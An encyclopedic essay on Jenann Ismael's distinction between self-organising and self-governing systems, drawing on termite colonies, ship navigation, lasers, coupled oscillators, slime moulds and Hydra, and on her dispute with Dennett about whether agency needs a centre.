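# Self-governing and self-organising systems, and whether agency needs a centre

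## What is the difference between governing oneself and merely being organised?

A system made of many parts can come to act as a unit through self-organisation or self-governance. In a self-organising system, each part responds to whatever is near it, and order appears in the whole without anything pooling the parts' information or directing them. A self-governing system collects information from its parts, combines it in a model of itself and its surroundings, and uses the result to direct the parts. The contrast comes from Jenann Ismael, a philosopher of physics and of mind. It bears on an old puzzle about agency, which is whether a thing needs some kind of centre before it can have aims, make decisions or be a self.

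### A termite colony and a ship

Termites build elaborate mounds, explore their territory, forage in organised parties and raid other colonies. Nothing in the colony corresponds to a soul, although the naturalist Eugène Marais credited it with one because the termites do these things so well. Each termite belongs to a caste and reacts in a fixed way to its immediate surroundings, including what other termites have just done to the nest. The queen gives no orders. Dennett (1989), in *The Origins of Selves*, calls her "more patient than agent", a treasure that the others protect.

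A ship on a long passage looks purposeful in much the same way: it holds a course, keeps off the rocks and arrives. In *Self-Organization and Self-Governance*, Ismael (2010) describes a ship whose crew members see as little of the whole as the termites do. One sailor looks after a piece of equipment, another performs a certain calculation and another passes on a message, each following a simple script without knowing what happens elsewhere on board. She stipulates that even the officers have no individual vision of the whole. But all the readings end up on a map that shows the ship's position in relation to its destination, and the crew's orders come from comparing the two.

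The sailors in this example are so ignorant that we can't explain the ship staying on course simply by saying that somebody clever is on board. Unlike the colony, the ship has a hub, a shared representation where information comes together and from which commands issue. The hub can be in one place, like a chart on a table, or spread out, like a pattern scattered through a computer's memory, as long as it does that job.

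In Ismael's more everyday example, a person watching ants stream across a floor can work out where the spilled sugar is and clean it up. No ant has that information, since each one follows a scent trail that earlier ants left. In a self-governing system, something inside the system works out this kind of information, as the watcher does, and the system's behaviour then depends on the result.

Ismael places the difference between self-governing and self-organising systems at a middle level, in the processing between stimulus and response. The two kinds are hard to distinguish at other levels, because both consist of small units responding to local conditions and both look purposeful from a distance. A brief look at a system's behaviour is therefore often not enough to tell which kind it is.

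### Four grades of system

In *On Being Someone*, Ismael (2014) places the contrast on a scale of four grades, starting with things that have hardly any organisation.

A simple group is any collection of things, however unrelated. The dust on a shelf is a simple group, and so are the Eiffel Tower and the coins in someone's pocket, taken together. In general, the shortest way to describe what a simple group does is to list what each member does.

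A dynamical system can be described more briefly, because bonds between its parts restrict how they can move relative to one another. In Ismael's example, a full description of a steam engine with n particles takes 6n numbers, three for each particle's position and three for its momentum. Somebody learning how the engine works needs only about twelve to track the relative positions of its moving parts. The engine is worth treating as one thing because its description can be shortened this much.

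Self-organising systems are dynamical systems in which order appears among interacting components without central control. Standard examples are termite colonies, schools of fish, unregulated crowds, traffic and free markets. The people in a crowd are physically separate, but each reacts to the movements of the others, and the crowd can seem to have a mind of its own.

A self-governing system has a procedure that gathers the information spread among its parts and uses it to decide what would be best for the whole. Ismael contrasts an army under central command with a loose band of rebels, and a society that holds elections and carries out the results with one that has no government. She requires the procedure to use a utility function, a ranking of outcomes by how good they are, that defines the good of the system as a whole. Producing a collective benefit is not enough to make a system self-governing.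 In Adam Smith's idealised market, traders who each pursue their own interest produce such a benefit, but no step in the process calculates it, so the market is only self-organising.

Ismael calls these divisions rough, and neither exclusive nor exhaustive. A person's heartbeat, immune responses and much of the control of balance are self-organised, while a decision to change jobs may go through deliberation. The share of behaviour that passes through the centre also varies widely. In one company the board may manage every detail, while in another the branches check in now and then for guidance. On her account, almost every actual self-governing system has self-organising processes underneath. Calling a system self-governing therefore means that it has a centre with some real influence on the parts, without specifying how much.

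Her 2014 account of self-government is somewhat more demanding than her 2010 account. In 2010 she counted a missile that navigates by onboard GPS as self-governing, alongside armies and centrally planned economies. In 2014 she asked for a procedure that weighs competing claims from subsystems (one appetite against another, or one group of citizens against another) and reaches an all-things-considered judgment. A missile has a target and an estimate of its position, but it is hard to see what competing claims it weighs. Steering by a model that includes oneself requires less than deliberating on behalf of a whole, so evidence that an animal or an organisation steers this way does not establish that it deliberates.

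The word "self-organisation" is much older than this scheme. Immanuel Kant applied the idea to living things in his *Critique of Judgment* (1790), and Weber and Varela (2002) write in *Life after Kant* that he arguably introduced the term into biology in its modern sense. The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), took up the term in the 1940s. But in *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), he denied that any system can, strictly speaking, change its own organisation, by which he meant the rule that takes it from one state to the next.

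### Feedback, control, information and representation

Much of the vocabulary in this area applies to both the colony and the ship. Both have feedback, which occurs when the effects of a process return to it as input, so feedback does not show that a system has a centre. On the ship, an order moves the rudder, the ship turns, and the next readings reflect the turn. In the colony, a termite alters the nest, which changes what the next termite does. Biologists call this indirect influence stigmergy, and the web page *Social insects* gives termites' response to the structure of their nest as an example.

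Control does not distinguish self-governing systems from self-organising ones, if control means only that one thing's state regularly determines what another thing does. Facts about the whole affect the parts in both kinds of system, as Ismael says. Control is distributed when many parts exert it using local information and none directs the rest, and central when it runs through a hub.

Ismael deliberately uses "information" in a thin sense. One thing contains information about another, within some range of circumstances, if the two vary together throughout that range. The pointer of a thermometer contains information about the temperature of a room so long as the instrument works normally and nobody holds a match to it. By this standard, information is everywhere. Even the arrangement of the planets carries information about itself, though nobody who didn't know the arrangement could use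 that information to learn it. A termite colony carries information about its own collective state in the same trivial way, simply by being in that state, but it has no process that collects the information and uses it for the colony as a whole.

A representation is a stored item that stands for something, which a system can consult, update and combine with other items. Ismael says she uses "representation" and "decision" only in the sense standard in computer science, so neither term implies consciousness. *Saving the Baby* (Ismael 2006) defines a map, in the ship's case, as any representation of the landscape whose form does not depend on where the ship is. The same chart of a coast serves a vessel anywhere along it. To steer by the chart, the crew must add their current position, which changes constantly. On a shopping mall map, the red dot labelled "you are here" provides this information.

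Philosophers disagree about whether representation is anything more than the right sort of covariation. In her 2007 book *The Situated Self*, Ismael allows that causal and informational accounts may fully explain representation in very simple creatures, but she thinks they leave out the part people play in settling what their own thoughts are about. Rupert (2007), in a review of the same title, finds her objection unfounded because causal theories already allow other thoughts, theories and even deliberate experiments to mediate the link between a concept and the thing it refers to. The contrast between colony and ship holds even if Rupert is right, because it depends on what happens to the information. The crew convert their readings to a common format, combine them with what the chart already holds and compute a course from the result, whereas a scent trail acts on each ant directly.

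### The dispute with Dennett

Ismael drew the distinction in answer to an argument about the human mind. Writing about multiple personality disorder in *Speaking for Our Selves*, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey and the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1989) asked whether a person must have some kind of supervisor inside. They answered that "most systems on earth that appear to have central controllers" have none, and gave the termite colony as their main example. If termites can manage without a master plan, perhaps the many subsystems of a brain can too.

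They also observed that although a nation has no single inner self, it does have a head of state who speaks for it, and that a human being may need an inner figurehead of the same sort. They called this figurehead a "Head of Mind" and gave it "a real, if limited, causal role", which accounts of the quarrel can easily obscure. Ismael's main target is the bolder view that the inner narrator is a fiction and does nothing to produce behaviour. She concedes in the 2006 paper that Dennett does not always write as though he held this view.

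She also accepts much of the science, including that termites need no leader, that no spot in the brain houses a self, and that much of what people do needs no central direction. But she rejects the inference from "there is no little commander in the head" to "there is no centre". The ship's map is a centre without being a commander. She took the ship example from Dennett, who had suggested it as a model of self-representation, and she credits Edwin Hutchins with developing it in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), where it illustrates thinking spread across many people and instruments.

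The 2006 paper was Ismael's first contribution to this dispute. *The Situated Self* followed a year later and treated mental representations as maps that people steer by. Her general theory of self-organisation and self-governance appeared online in 2010 and in print in 2011, and the 2014 chapter applied it to the question of what the "I" is that acts when I act. Her 2016 book, *How Physics Makes Us Free*, turned mainly to free will. According to Hoefer's (2016) review of the book, she replaces the picture of the self as an indivisible soul with that of a corporation whose executive committee has good but incomplete access to what is going on. Hoefer finds it unclear what conscious experience contributes to such a process, and notes that Ismael admits this.

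### Three questions that come apart

When people say a system has "a mind of its own", they tend to conflate whether its control is central, whether its behaviour is goal-directed, and whether it literally has beliefs, desires and intentions. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

Behaviour is goal-directed, in a minimal sense, when it reaches an end from different starting points and recovers from disturbance. When a hydra, a small freshwater animal, is cut in half, the upper part grows a new tail and the lower part grows a new head. This looks like a clear case of recovery, and Ismael uses the hydra as an example of order without central coordination. A system can also have a central controller without being goal-directed. A single timer that switches on every street lamp in a town at six o'clock is a central controller, but it will keep switching at six even if a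 storm has brought the lamps down. A centre can also deliberate to little effect. Ismael compares people whose behaviour follows whichever appetite is strongest to countries with ineffective governments.

Whether intentional description is literally true is a separate question. Dennett recommends the intentional stance, predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He applies it to both termite colonies and people, and in a passage Ismael quotes, he finds "no theoretically motivated threshold" between literal and as-if cases. He could grant that the ship has a hub and still deny that the hub marks such a threshold. Ismael thinks it does, because in a self-governing system, talk of goals and of reasoning about means describes an actual internal process that produces the behaviour.

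Even she qualifies the claim, calling self-governance a "prelinguistic and preintentional platform" for the richer notions of belief and desire that come with language. In the 2014 chapter she ties being an intentional system in one's own right to having a collective voice, a single stream of judgments that belong to the whole and not to its parts, like the verdict of a jury. The GPS missile steers by a model of its surroundings but has no such voice. Finding a hub inside it would show that its control is central, but would not settle whether it wants to reach its target.

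## How does order arise with nothing in charge?

The parts of a self-organising system together produce a shared condition, such as a beam of light or a chemical field, and that condition in turn affects each part. Ismael takes this account from Hermann Haken, a German laser physicist who in the 1970s founded a general theory of such processes, which he called synergetics.

### The laser

In a ruby laser, an outside energy source called the pump excites atoms in a crystal, and each atom gives off its surplus energy as a train of light waves. When the pumping is weak, these waves are out of step and the crystal glows like a lamp. But a wave that strikes an excited atom can make the atom emit light in step with it, which strengthens the wave. Mirrors send the light back and forth through the crystal, giving a wave many chances to grow, while some light leaks away. Above a certain pumping strength,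 the amplification exceeds the losses, and one wave grows until the atoms oscillate in step with it.

Ismael compares the change in a laser to the moment when an orchestra stops tuning and begins to play, except that the laser has no conductor. The pump supplies energy but does not set the timing of the light waves.

Haken calls the amplitude of the winning wave an order parameter, a variable that summarises the collective state of many parts and in turn influences each of them. He says the wave "enslaves" the atoms, and calls this circular causality because the atoms generate the wave that synchronises them.

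The slaving principle depends on a difference in speed. Let q be the strength of a slowly changing collective pattern, and let s be some property of the parts that settles quickly. A simple textbook pair of equations is:

dq/dt = λq − qs

ds/dt = −βs + q²

If β is much larger than λ, s settles almost at once at q²/β and then follows q as q drifts. Substituting that value into the first equation gives dq/dt = λq − q³/β. This equation no longer contains the fast variable s, which can be calculated from q. A laser has an enormous number of fast variables, so one equation for the light replaces all those equations for atoms.

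A small chance pattern dies away when λ is negative. When λ is positive, it grows until the cubic term stops it at q = √(λβ). In a laser, stronger pumping raises λ, which passes through zero at the threshold. Haken's review *Cooperative phenomena in systems far from thermal equilibrium and in nonphysical systems* (1975) treats this threshold as closely analogous to a phase transition, such as a metal becoming superconducting. In both cases, disturbances fade more and more slowly as the system approaches the transition.

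### Oscillators that fall into step

A model that the Japanese physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto introduced in 1975 makes it possible to see exactly what each part responds to. It describes N oscillators, which could be anything that repeats a cycle, such as flashing fireflies. Oscillator i has a phase θᵢ, its current position in the cycle, and a natural frequency ωᵢ, the speed at which it would run alone. Each one speeds up when the others are slightly ahead of it and slows down when they are slightly behind:

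dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + (K/N) Σⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

K is the strength of the coupling. To describe the group as a whole, picture the oscillators as runners on a circular track of radius 1 and find their average position. Its distance from the middle of the track is r, and its direction is ψ. If the runners are evenly spread, r is 0, and if they are all in one place, r is 1. With these two quantities the same equation becomes:

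dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + K r sin(ψ − θᵢ)

The other oscillators now appear only through r and ψ. The pull on each oscillator has strength Kr, so it grows as the group comes into step. Oscillators lock to the group's frequency if their natural frequencies lie within Kr of it, and the rest drift.

Synchrony begins when the coupling K reaches a critical value, K_c. For a very large population whose frequencies have a symmetric distribution with one peak, K_c = 2/(πg(0)), where g(0) is the height of the peak. A Lorentzian distribution, a bell-shaped curve with long tails, has a peak of height 1/(πγ), where γ is half the curve's width at half its maximum height. Its critical coupling is therefore 2γ, which is 1 when γ is 0.5. Above that value, the degree of synchrony is r = √(1 − K_c/K).

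| Coupling K | Order parameter r | Share of oscillators locked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | none |
| 1.25 | √0.2 ≈ 0.45 | about 54% |
| 2 | √0.5 ≈ 0.71 | about 78% |

For this distribution, r can follow its own equation, dr/dt = (K/2 − γ)r − (K/2)r³, which has the same form as the equation for the laser pattern. When the coupling K is 0.8, the coefficient of r is −0.1, so a chance bunching of the oscillators fades. When K is 1.25, the coefficient is +0.125, so the bunching grows until the cubic term stops it, although each oscillator still follows the same rule.

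Each oscillator therefore responds to information about the whole, in Ismael's thin sense of information, although none of them calculates r. One objection comes from a physical version of the model, in which metronomes sit on a board that is free to slide. They often fall into step because each one pushes the board and the board's motion nudges them all. The board adds up the pushes, so it might seem to be a hub.

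Ismael considers a similar suggestion, that the parts of a self-organising system generate a distributed model of the system in the form of a field. She replies that a self-governing system also re-expresses the information it collects, keeping objective information (the chart) apart from self-locating information (the ship's current position), and that this allows new kinds of computation. The board does nothing further with the sum of the pushes. It keeps no record of earlier sums, has no target to compare them with, and affects each metronome according to a fixed rule. An engineer who measured the synchrony (r) and adjusted the coupling strength (K) to reach a chosen level would add a comparison between the state of the whole and a goal, which the Kuramoto model lacks.

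### How slime mould cells gather

Ismael's most detailed biological case is the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum*. She calls it a fungus, which is an understandable mistake because it produces spores on a stalk. Reid and Latty (2016) classify slime moulds as Mycetozoa, a group that biologists now place among the amoebae. *D. discoideum* is a cellular slime mould and spends much of its life as separate cells that eat bacteria.

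A memoir of the biologist John Tyler Bonner from the National Academy of Sciences (2025) explains why the species attracted so much interest. Most many-celled organisms grow by the repeated division of one cell, but this one assembles itself from cells that were living apart. It does so in several steps:

1. The bacteria run out, and the starving cells begin to make and detect a chemical signal, cyclic AMP (cAMP).
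2. Some cells release a pulse of cAMP, which spreads through the surroundings.
3. A neighbouring cell that detects the pulse releases one of its own, and for a short time afterwards it cannot respond again. The signal therefore travels outwards as a wave, often in a spiral, while an enzyme clears away the old cAMP.
4. Each cell crawls towards higher concentrations of cAMP, and so towards the source of the waves.
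5. The cells merge into streams and then a mound, which becomes a crawling slug and finally a stalk topped with spores.

The fourth step is complicated because the concentration around a cell changes as a wave passes. It is higher first on the side facing the source and then on the opposite side, so a cell that only followed the gradient might go forward and then back. Using computer simulations, Dilão and Hauser (2013, *Chemotaxis with directional sensing during Dictyostelium aggregation*) found that the force driving the cells depends on the wave's direction of travel as well as on the gradient.

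Local rules are enough to produce much of the large-scale pattern. In *Computer simulation of aggregation in Dictyostelium discoideum* (1978), each simulated cell followed rules for moving, releasing the signal and responding to it. The population produced travelling waves, branching streams and spiral centres, and slower centres synchronised with faster ones.

#### The search for pacemakers

Because the waves spread from centres, biologists suspected that special cells there set the pace. Brian Shaffer, a British biologist, explained the pulses of inward movement as responses to a series of impulses from the centre. But experimenters often failed to show that the centre was especially active in producing the attractant, then called acrasin.

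The physicist Evelyn Fox Keller and the applied mathematician Lee Segel tried doing without special cells. In their model, Keller and Segel (1970), in *Initiation of Slime Mold Aggregation Viewed as an Instability*, began with identical amoebae spread evenly over a surface and asked when a small chance clump would grow. A clump makes more attractant, which draws in more cells, which make still more. Meanwhile, the cells' random wandering spreads the clump out, and the attractant decays. In the simplest case, where a cell's output does not depend on how much attractant surrounds it, the clump grows if

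D₁f / (D₂k) > 1

Here f is the rate at which each cell makes attractant, D₁ measures how strongly the cells move in response to a gradient, D₂ measures their random movement, and k is the effective decay rate of the attractant. If cells also make more attractant when there is more of it around them, the left side gains another positive term and aggregation begins more easily.

Early in the life cycle, the ratio is below 1 and clumps disperse. As the cells starve, their properties change and the ratio rises above 1, so any small unevenness can start a centre. Bonner's group had just found that both sensitivity to the attractant and its rate of production rise about a hundredfold around the start of aggregation. Together, these increases would multiply the ratio about ten thousandfold if nothing else changed. The non-aggregating mutants they had examined showed no such rise.

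The model also predicted that amoebae confined to smaller drops of water would begin to aggregate later, a delay Theo Konijn had already reported. It was less successful at predicting the spacing of centres, because the first disturbance to grow in the simplified equations is infinitely wide. Keller and Segel expected a fuller model to give a finite distance. They did not explain what caused the changes inside the cells. They concluded that aggregation could start without special centres, though such centres might still play a part.

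Keller returned to the episode in "The Force of the 'Pacemaker' Concept in Theories of Aggregation in Cellular Slime Mold", which Yeghiayan's bibliography of her work dates to 1982. She argued that biologists had accepted pacemaker cells too readily because they found explanations with a central governor more natural than the evidence warranted. Her later history of the field, *Organisms, Machines, and Thunderstorms* (2009), presents the 1970 model as the first to link this kind of physical instability directly to a real biological system.

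Later work partly revived the idea that aggregation has centres, but not the idea that special cells create them. *Pacemakers in aggregation fields of Dictyostelium discoideum* analyses whether one cell could send out periodic signals by itself, and finds that this depends on how strongly the cell stimulates its own production of cAMP compared with how fast the cAMP diffuses away and breaks down. In 2010 Thomas Gregor and colleagues imaged living cells and reported that pulses kept coming from the same spot even though cells were constantly moving in and out of it, so no fixed set of cells was the pacemaker in those populations.

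Even a permanent pacemaker cell would not be a hub, because it would only send out a beat, like the street-lamp timer in the previous section, without gathering information about the colony or working out what the colony should do.

### Does Hydra have a centre?

Hydra is a harder case, because one small region has an unusually strong influence on the rest of its body. In 1909 the biologist Ethel Browne grafted tissue from near the mouth of one hydra into the side of another, and the host's own cells formed a new head and body axis around the graft. Biologists call this region the head organiser. Its signals promote head formation nearby, and an intact head prevents other heads from forming further down the body.

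When someone cuts a hydra across the middle, the lower half loses this inhibition. The tendency to form a head weakens with distance from the old head, so in the lower half it is strongest at the cut, where a new organiser develops. A related gradient favours a foot at the cut end of the upper half. In Ismael's account, a chemical field switches genes on or off according to its local concentration, so each cell can respond appropriately without information about which half is missing.

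The organiser also arises by self-organisation. In 1972 Alfred Gierer and colleagues separated hydras into individual cells and pressed them into clumps, which developed into complete animals. Separating the cells had destroyed their original arrangement, so new organisers had to form. In the same year Gierer and Hans Meinhardt proposed a mechanism in which one substance promotes its own production and acts over a short range, while a second substance inhibits the first and spreads further. A small local excess of the first substance can then grow until a head forms there, while the second substance suppresses competing heads at a distance.

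An established organiser in Hydra directs the tissue around it, so Ismael's claim that regeneration involves "no centralized coordination or control" is too strong if it means that every region has equal influence. As far as this evidence goes, her claim does hold in the sense that matters for her distinction. Nothing in these experiments indicates that the organiser is a hub, which would collect information from the rest of the body, combine it in a model of the animal and choose a plan of growth.

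### What guides building termites

The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word "stigmergy" in 1959 for the way termites influence one another through the nest. He proposed that a pellet of soil left by one termite stimulates others to add pellets in the same place, so that a chance heap becomes a pillar. In later models, fresh pellets give off a "cement pheromone", a scent that attracts termites and evaporates with time. The process then resembles slime mould aggregation, since a larger heap attracts more building and so grows faster.

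Biologists still disagree about which cue the termites use. Some experiments pointed to freshly worked soil, and others to the curvature of the surface. In 2024, Giulio Facchini, Andrea Perna and colleagues reported that these findings may be reconcilable. They gave *Coptotermes gestroi* termites small arenas with raised features and recorded where the insects picked up and dropped pellets. The termites collected pellets wherever they were, but dropped them mainly at strongly curved places and at boundaries between different materials. Water evaporated rapidly at all these places. The researchers showed that evaporation increases with the curvature of a moist surface, so termites could detect shape indirectly, by sensing moisture.

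This would explain how a pillar gets taller without a plan. Its sharply curved tip dries quickly, so the insects add more pellets there. The experiment covered the early stages of building by one species, so it does not show how other species shape the chambers and shafts of a full-sized mound.

Unlike laser light, a termite nest lasts after its builders have moved on. This makes it a kind of external memory, like a ship's chart. But a pillar in the nest affects only the termites that come near it, and always through the same local mechanism, whereas a ship's crew can consult a chart about a coast that is still days away and use it to plan a course to a destination they chose that morning.

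### What counts as self-organisation?

These examples leave much room for disagreement about how to define self-organisation in general. *Self-organization of brain function* (Haken, 2008) defines it as a process in which a system of many parts takes shape, or comes to work in a certain way, "without specific interference" from any outside agent. Haken says plants and animals grow this way, whereas a sculpture needs a sculptor.

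The word "specific" matters because someone who turns up a laser's pump brings about the order in its light but does not arrange the waves. In his online notebook *self organization*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi calls distinguishing self-organisation from organisation by something else the problem of "exorcising demons", and says he has only the vaguest idea how to solve it.

Haken's definition excludes an organiser outside the system, while Ismael's excludes a centre of information and control inside it. A ship whose own crew steer by a chart has no outside agent directing it, so it could count as self-organising for Haken but not for Ismael. She acknowledges that "self-organising" has no generally accepted definition, and leaves open whether self-governing systems are a special kind of self-organising system or a separate class.

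In *Self-Organization, Emergence, and Constraint in Complex Natural Systems*, the philosopher Jonathan Lawhead looks instead at how a system developed. For him, a self-organising system is "among its own biggest influences". A child's brain qualifies because the child increasingly shapes the surroundings that in turn shape the brain. An atom-by-atom copy built in a laboratory would be equally organised but not self-organised, since its builders did nearly all the organising. On this view, a self-organising system can contain a hub, because the hub may be one of the things that developed.

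Lawhead also separates order from organisation. A crystal is highly ordered but not very organised, because it responds to most disturbances in much the same way. An ant colony just torn open by a digger is disordered but still organised, because its castes and patterns of response constrain what happens next. Keller makes a related objection to how physicists use the term. Stripes, whirls and convection rolls can form spontaneously and be very complex, but they lack the function, purpose and agency of living things. In her view, nobody has yet explained how these could emerge from the dynamics of a uniform collection of simple elements.

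Carlos Gershenson, a computer scientist who studies complex systems, doubts that a strict definition of self-organisation is worth pursuing. In *Self-Organizing Systems* (2024) he argues that self-organisation is a way of describing systems, not a property they have in themselves. Entropy, a common measure of disorder, can rise or fall for the same system depending on how finely an observer divides up its states. In an example he borrows from the cyberneticist Stafford Beer, ice cream warming at room temperature becomes more disordered by the thermodynamic measure but better organised for eating, since it approaches a pleasant temperature and texture.

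Gershenson therefore argues that calling a system self-organising is useful when we want to relate interactions among its parts to a pattern or function of the whole. For example, the description helps in studying how people's interactions produce a society's fashions and laws, which then influence those people, but it adds nothing when measuring their average height.

Ismael could accept much of this, since her argument needs no sharp boundary around self-organisation. It does need a difference between systems that collect and re-express information about themselves and those that do not. A ship's crew either plot their readings on a chart or they don't, however finely an observer divides up the ship's states. It is harder to decide what counts as a chart inside an animal or an institution, and an observer's choice of description may matter more there.

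## How does a self-governing system steer itself?

A self-governing system steers by repeatedly working out where it is, comparing that with where it is heading, acting, and sensing what its action has changed. Ismael calls this the self-representational loop and illustrates it with a ship whose crew members know almost nothing about the voyage.

### One turn of the loop

In Ismael's 2006 version of the example, one turn goes as follows:

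1. Crew members sight landmarks and read instruments.
2. Others convert these readings, through several intermediate forms, into a fix, which is an estimate of the ship's coordinates.
3. Somebody plots the fix on a map, for instance by placing a small model of the ship there, pointing the right way.
4. An officer, a team of officers or a computer compares the plotted position with the destination, and uses the map to work out and compare possible routes.
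5. The result is a decision such as "head due north", which the crew turn into settings for the rudder and engines.
6. The ship moves, its surroundings look different, and the crew take new sightings.

The new position may also give the officers a reason to change the destination. The process is a loop because the orders in one round partly cause the readings in the next.

No crew member needs to understand all this. Ismael compares the sailors to cellular automata, grids of simple cells that each change according to a fixed rule and the state of their neighbours. The simplest jobs in real navigation come close to this. In *Learning from Error*, a study of navigation teams on large naval ships, Seifert and Hutchins note that the person reading a bearing (the compass direction of a landmark) may see it as no more than three digits on a scale. The plotter, who draws bearings on the chart, turns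 the digits back into a direction.

The map leaves out most of what happens on board, including the steps that turn readings into a position fix and orders into movement. Ismael suggests that how much it should include depends partly on how often these background processes go wrong. If they broke down, she says, the map would need to represent them too.

### Where things are, and where the ship is

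Suppose a chart gives positions in nautical miles east and north of a marked point. The harbour is at (6, 8), and a reef covers everything within a mile of (3, 4). Fog hides all landmarks from a ship's crew, and their depth sounder reads 30 metres. The chart shows that depth at two places where the ship might be, A at (0, 0) and B at (6, 0). The crew last fixed their position at (−6, 0) and have steamed due east at 6 knots since, so they are at A if one hour has passed and at B if two have.

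The harbour is 8 miles due north of B, and the way is clear. The straight course from A is 10 miles but crosses the middle of the reef. The crew could go around it through (0, 8), a distance of 14 miles, or through (6, 3), about 11.7 miles. They choose the shorter route and steer 63°, measured clockwise from north. If they decide to head for an anchorage at (6, −6) instead, the orders change again.

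| Plotted position | Order if bound for the harbour | Order if bound for the anchorage |
|---|---|---|
| A (0, 0) | Steer 63° to (6, 3), then due north | Steer 135° |
| B (6, 0) | Steer due north | Steer due south |

The depth sounder reads 30 metres in all four cases, so a crew with one fixed response to that depth would be right in at most one of them.

The positions of the harbour and reef are objective information, and they stay the same when the ship moves from A to B. The self-locating information is a single pair of numbers, which changes all the time. A crew that recorded everything relative to the ship would have the reef 4 miles north and 3 miles east at A, but 4 miles north and 3 miles west at B. Whenever the ship moved, they would have to update every entry by subtracting the ship's movement. They would then choose the same courses as a crew with a chart, so the chart is not strictly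 necessary. But it lets the crew easily use what other people found out at other times and places, such as the position of the reef, which a surveyor may have plotted a century ago.

A trainee's mistake in Seifert and Hutchins's study shows what happens when someone plans a course without accounting for their present position. At noon, with the ship directly west of the harbour, someone asked him how far west it could go and still be back by 1600. He marked off four hours' travel from the harbour entrance. If the ship was already an hour out (a figure added here for illustration), it would have reached his mark at 1500 and got back at 1900. He should have set aside one of the four hours for the return from the ship's present position and allowed half of the remaining three for going further west.

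Navigators can also manage without a paper chart. Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, argues that Western and traditional Micronesian navigation solve the same computational problem with different representations. According to Charles Bazerman's review of the book, in *Review Symposium* (Keller and Bazerman, 1996), Micronesian navigators watch how neighbouring islands line up with the moving sun and stars, and imagine islands where none are visible. They keep track of places beyond the horizon, as the loop requires. It is less clear that they separate objective from self-locating information as sharply as a chart does, since their method stays close to the view from the vessel.

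### Why the influence must run both ways

Ismael lets the time between rounds shrink until the map and the ship influence each other continuously. She says a pair of coupled equations would then describe them, though she does not write any out. A simple pair might use x for the ship's actual distance along a course, m for the distance marked on the map, and g for the goal:

dx/dt = a(g − m)

dm/dt = k(x − m)

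In the first equation, the ship's speed is a times the distance left to the goal on the map. In the second, the crew move the mark on the map towards the ship's true position at a rate k. If a and k are both positive, the ship settles at the goal, but if the corrections are slow (k less than 4a), it first overshoots and turns back. If the corrections stop (k = 0), the mark stays where it is and the ship passes the goal at a steady speed.

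Ismael uses a clock and its maker to explain what is missing when influence runs only one way. The clockmaker determines how the hands will move and then leaves, and nothing the clock does affects the clockmaker. We can describe the two separately, so we can say either that the clock governs itself or that something outside governs it, whichever is more convenient. She similarly compares two imaginary creators, one who makes a world and leaves it to run, and another who influences the motion of every particle and changes in response to those motions. Only the second creator and its world form a single self-governing system.

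She goes further and says that in interesting cases, nobody can separate the controller from the controlled. An engineer can still tell a ship's navigation computer from its rudder and unplug one from the other, but while they are connected, nobody can work out what one will do without taking the other into account.

Two-way influence isn't sufficient for self-governance either. Ismael illustrates coupled equations with two pendulums on a wall that disturb each other through the wall's vibrations, and neither pendulum is a model of anything. The light and the atoms in a laser also influence each other. The ship has this kind of coupling too, but one side of the coupling is a representation that includes the ship's position and its goal.

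The clockmaker test depends on coupling rather than distance so, oddly, someone who flies a drone from another continent, watching its camera and correcting its course, seems to belong to the same self-governing system as the drone. Anyone who says instead that the pilot governs the drone from outside needs a further account of where a system ends.

The orders also have to reach the parts that move. Ismael describes an arrangement, which she attributes to Dennett, where information reaches a central map and is used in deliberation, but the conclusions come out only as talk and other mechanisms control the body. Similarly, a ship's officers might plot every fix, debate the route and write reports for the owners while the helmsman steers by something else. We could test whether the chart helps to steer the ship by moving the mark on it and seeing whether the ship changes course.

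### A hub without a place

In a footnote, Ismael says that the map can be "virtual and distributed". In the 2006 version, she puts the map on a screen only so that an onlooker can follow it. The ship would steer just as well without the screen, provided the parts that need the information could get it in a usable form. The reasoning can take any form, such as inferences between sentences, changes to an image or shifting patterns of activity in a network.

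A distributed map differs from distributed control. Suppose one computer stores the depths and another stores the ship's position. If every route calculation uses both, and a correction to either can change the next order, the two records work as one map. If ten sailors instead each keep their own chart, correct it from their own sightings and act on it without sharing information, the ship has ten maps and no hub, even if all the charts hang in the same room.

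To find a hub, an investigator therefore has to trace how a system uses its information, because looking for a special place isn't enough. Such tracing is much harder in a brain than on a ship.

### Three kinds of unity

According to Ismael, an internal standpoint of this sort gives a system several kinds of unity that engines and ant colonies lack. She focuses on three, which she calls synthetic unity, univocity and dynamical unity.

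Synthetic unity comes from putting information from different sources into one frame of reference. Suppose the fog lifts while the ship is at B, and three sailors take bearings. The harbour light at (6, 8) is due north, a tower at (10, 0) is due east, and a church at (10, 4) is at 45°. The first bearing places the ship on a north–south line and the second on an east–west line. When the plotter draws all three lines on the chart, they cross at (6, 0), a position that no single bearing gives. Writing the three numbers in a notebook would not be enough, because the plotter has to relate each number to a landmark and all the landmarks to one grid. Ismael compares this to detectives connecting a bang that one witness heard with a flash that another saw.

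Combining information also exposes mistakes. The church's line should pass through the same point as the other two, but if the third sailor swaps the digits and reports 54°, the lines form a triangle with sides between one and two miles long. Two lines are enough to define a position, but Seifert and Hutchins report that navigation teams always plot three because an unusually large triangle shows that something is wrong. The teams made a surprising number of errors but detected and corrected nearly all of them.

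Univocity means having one voice. In 2006 Ismael said that a system gains a collective voice when it resolves streams of information that may compete into a single coherent one. By that standard, a chart might have a voice if the officers have agreed to mark one position on it. In 2014 Ismael also required the stream to take a linguistic form in which the system can ascribe beliefs and intentions to itself, as a jury does when it announces a verdict. A chart can't do that, although an officer could do it on the ship's behalf. The stricter standard also commits the system to consistency. Two officers can disagree about the ship's position without either contradicting himself, but if both speak officially for the ship, its statements conflict.

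Dynamical unity exists when the parts act under the command of a single voice. A ship's helm and engine room can work together without communicating directly, because their orders come from the same plan. Ismael also mentions a committee that agrees on a plan and disbands, after which each member carries out part of it.

The three kinds of unity support one another, but they can occur separately. A weather office combines readings from hundreds of stations into one map and issues a single forecast, but it doesn't direct the ships that listen to it. A drummer who sets the pace for a galley's rowers gives them all one command without combining any information about the galley's position.

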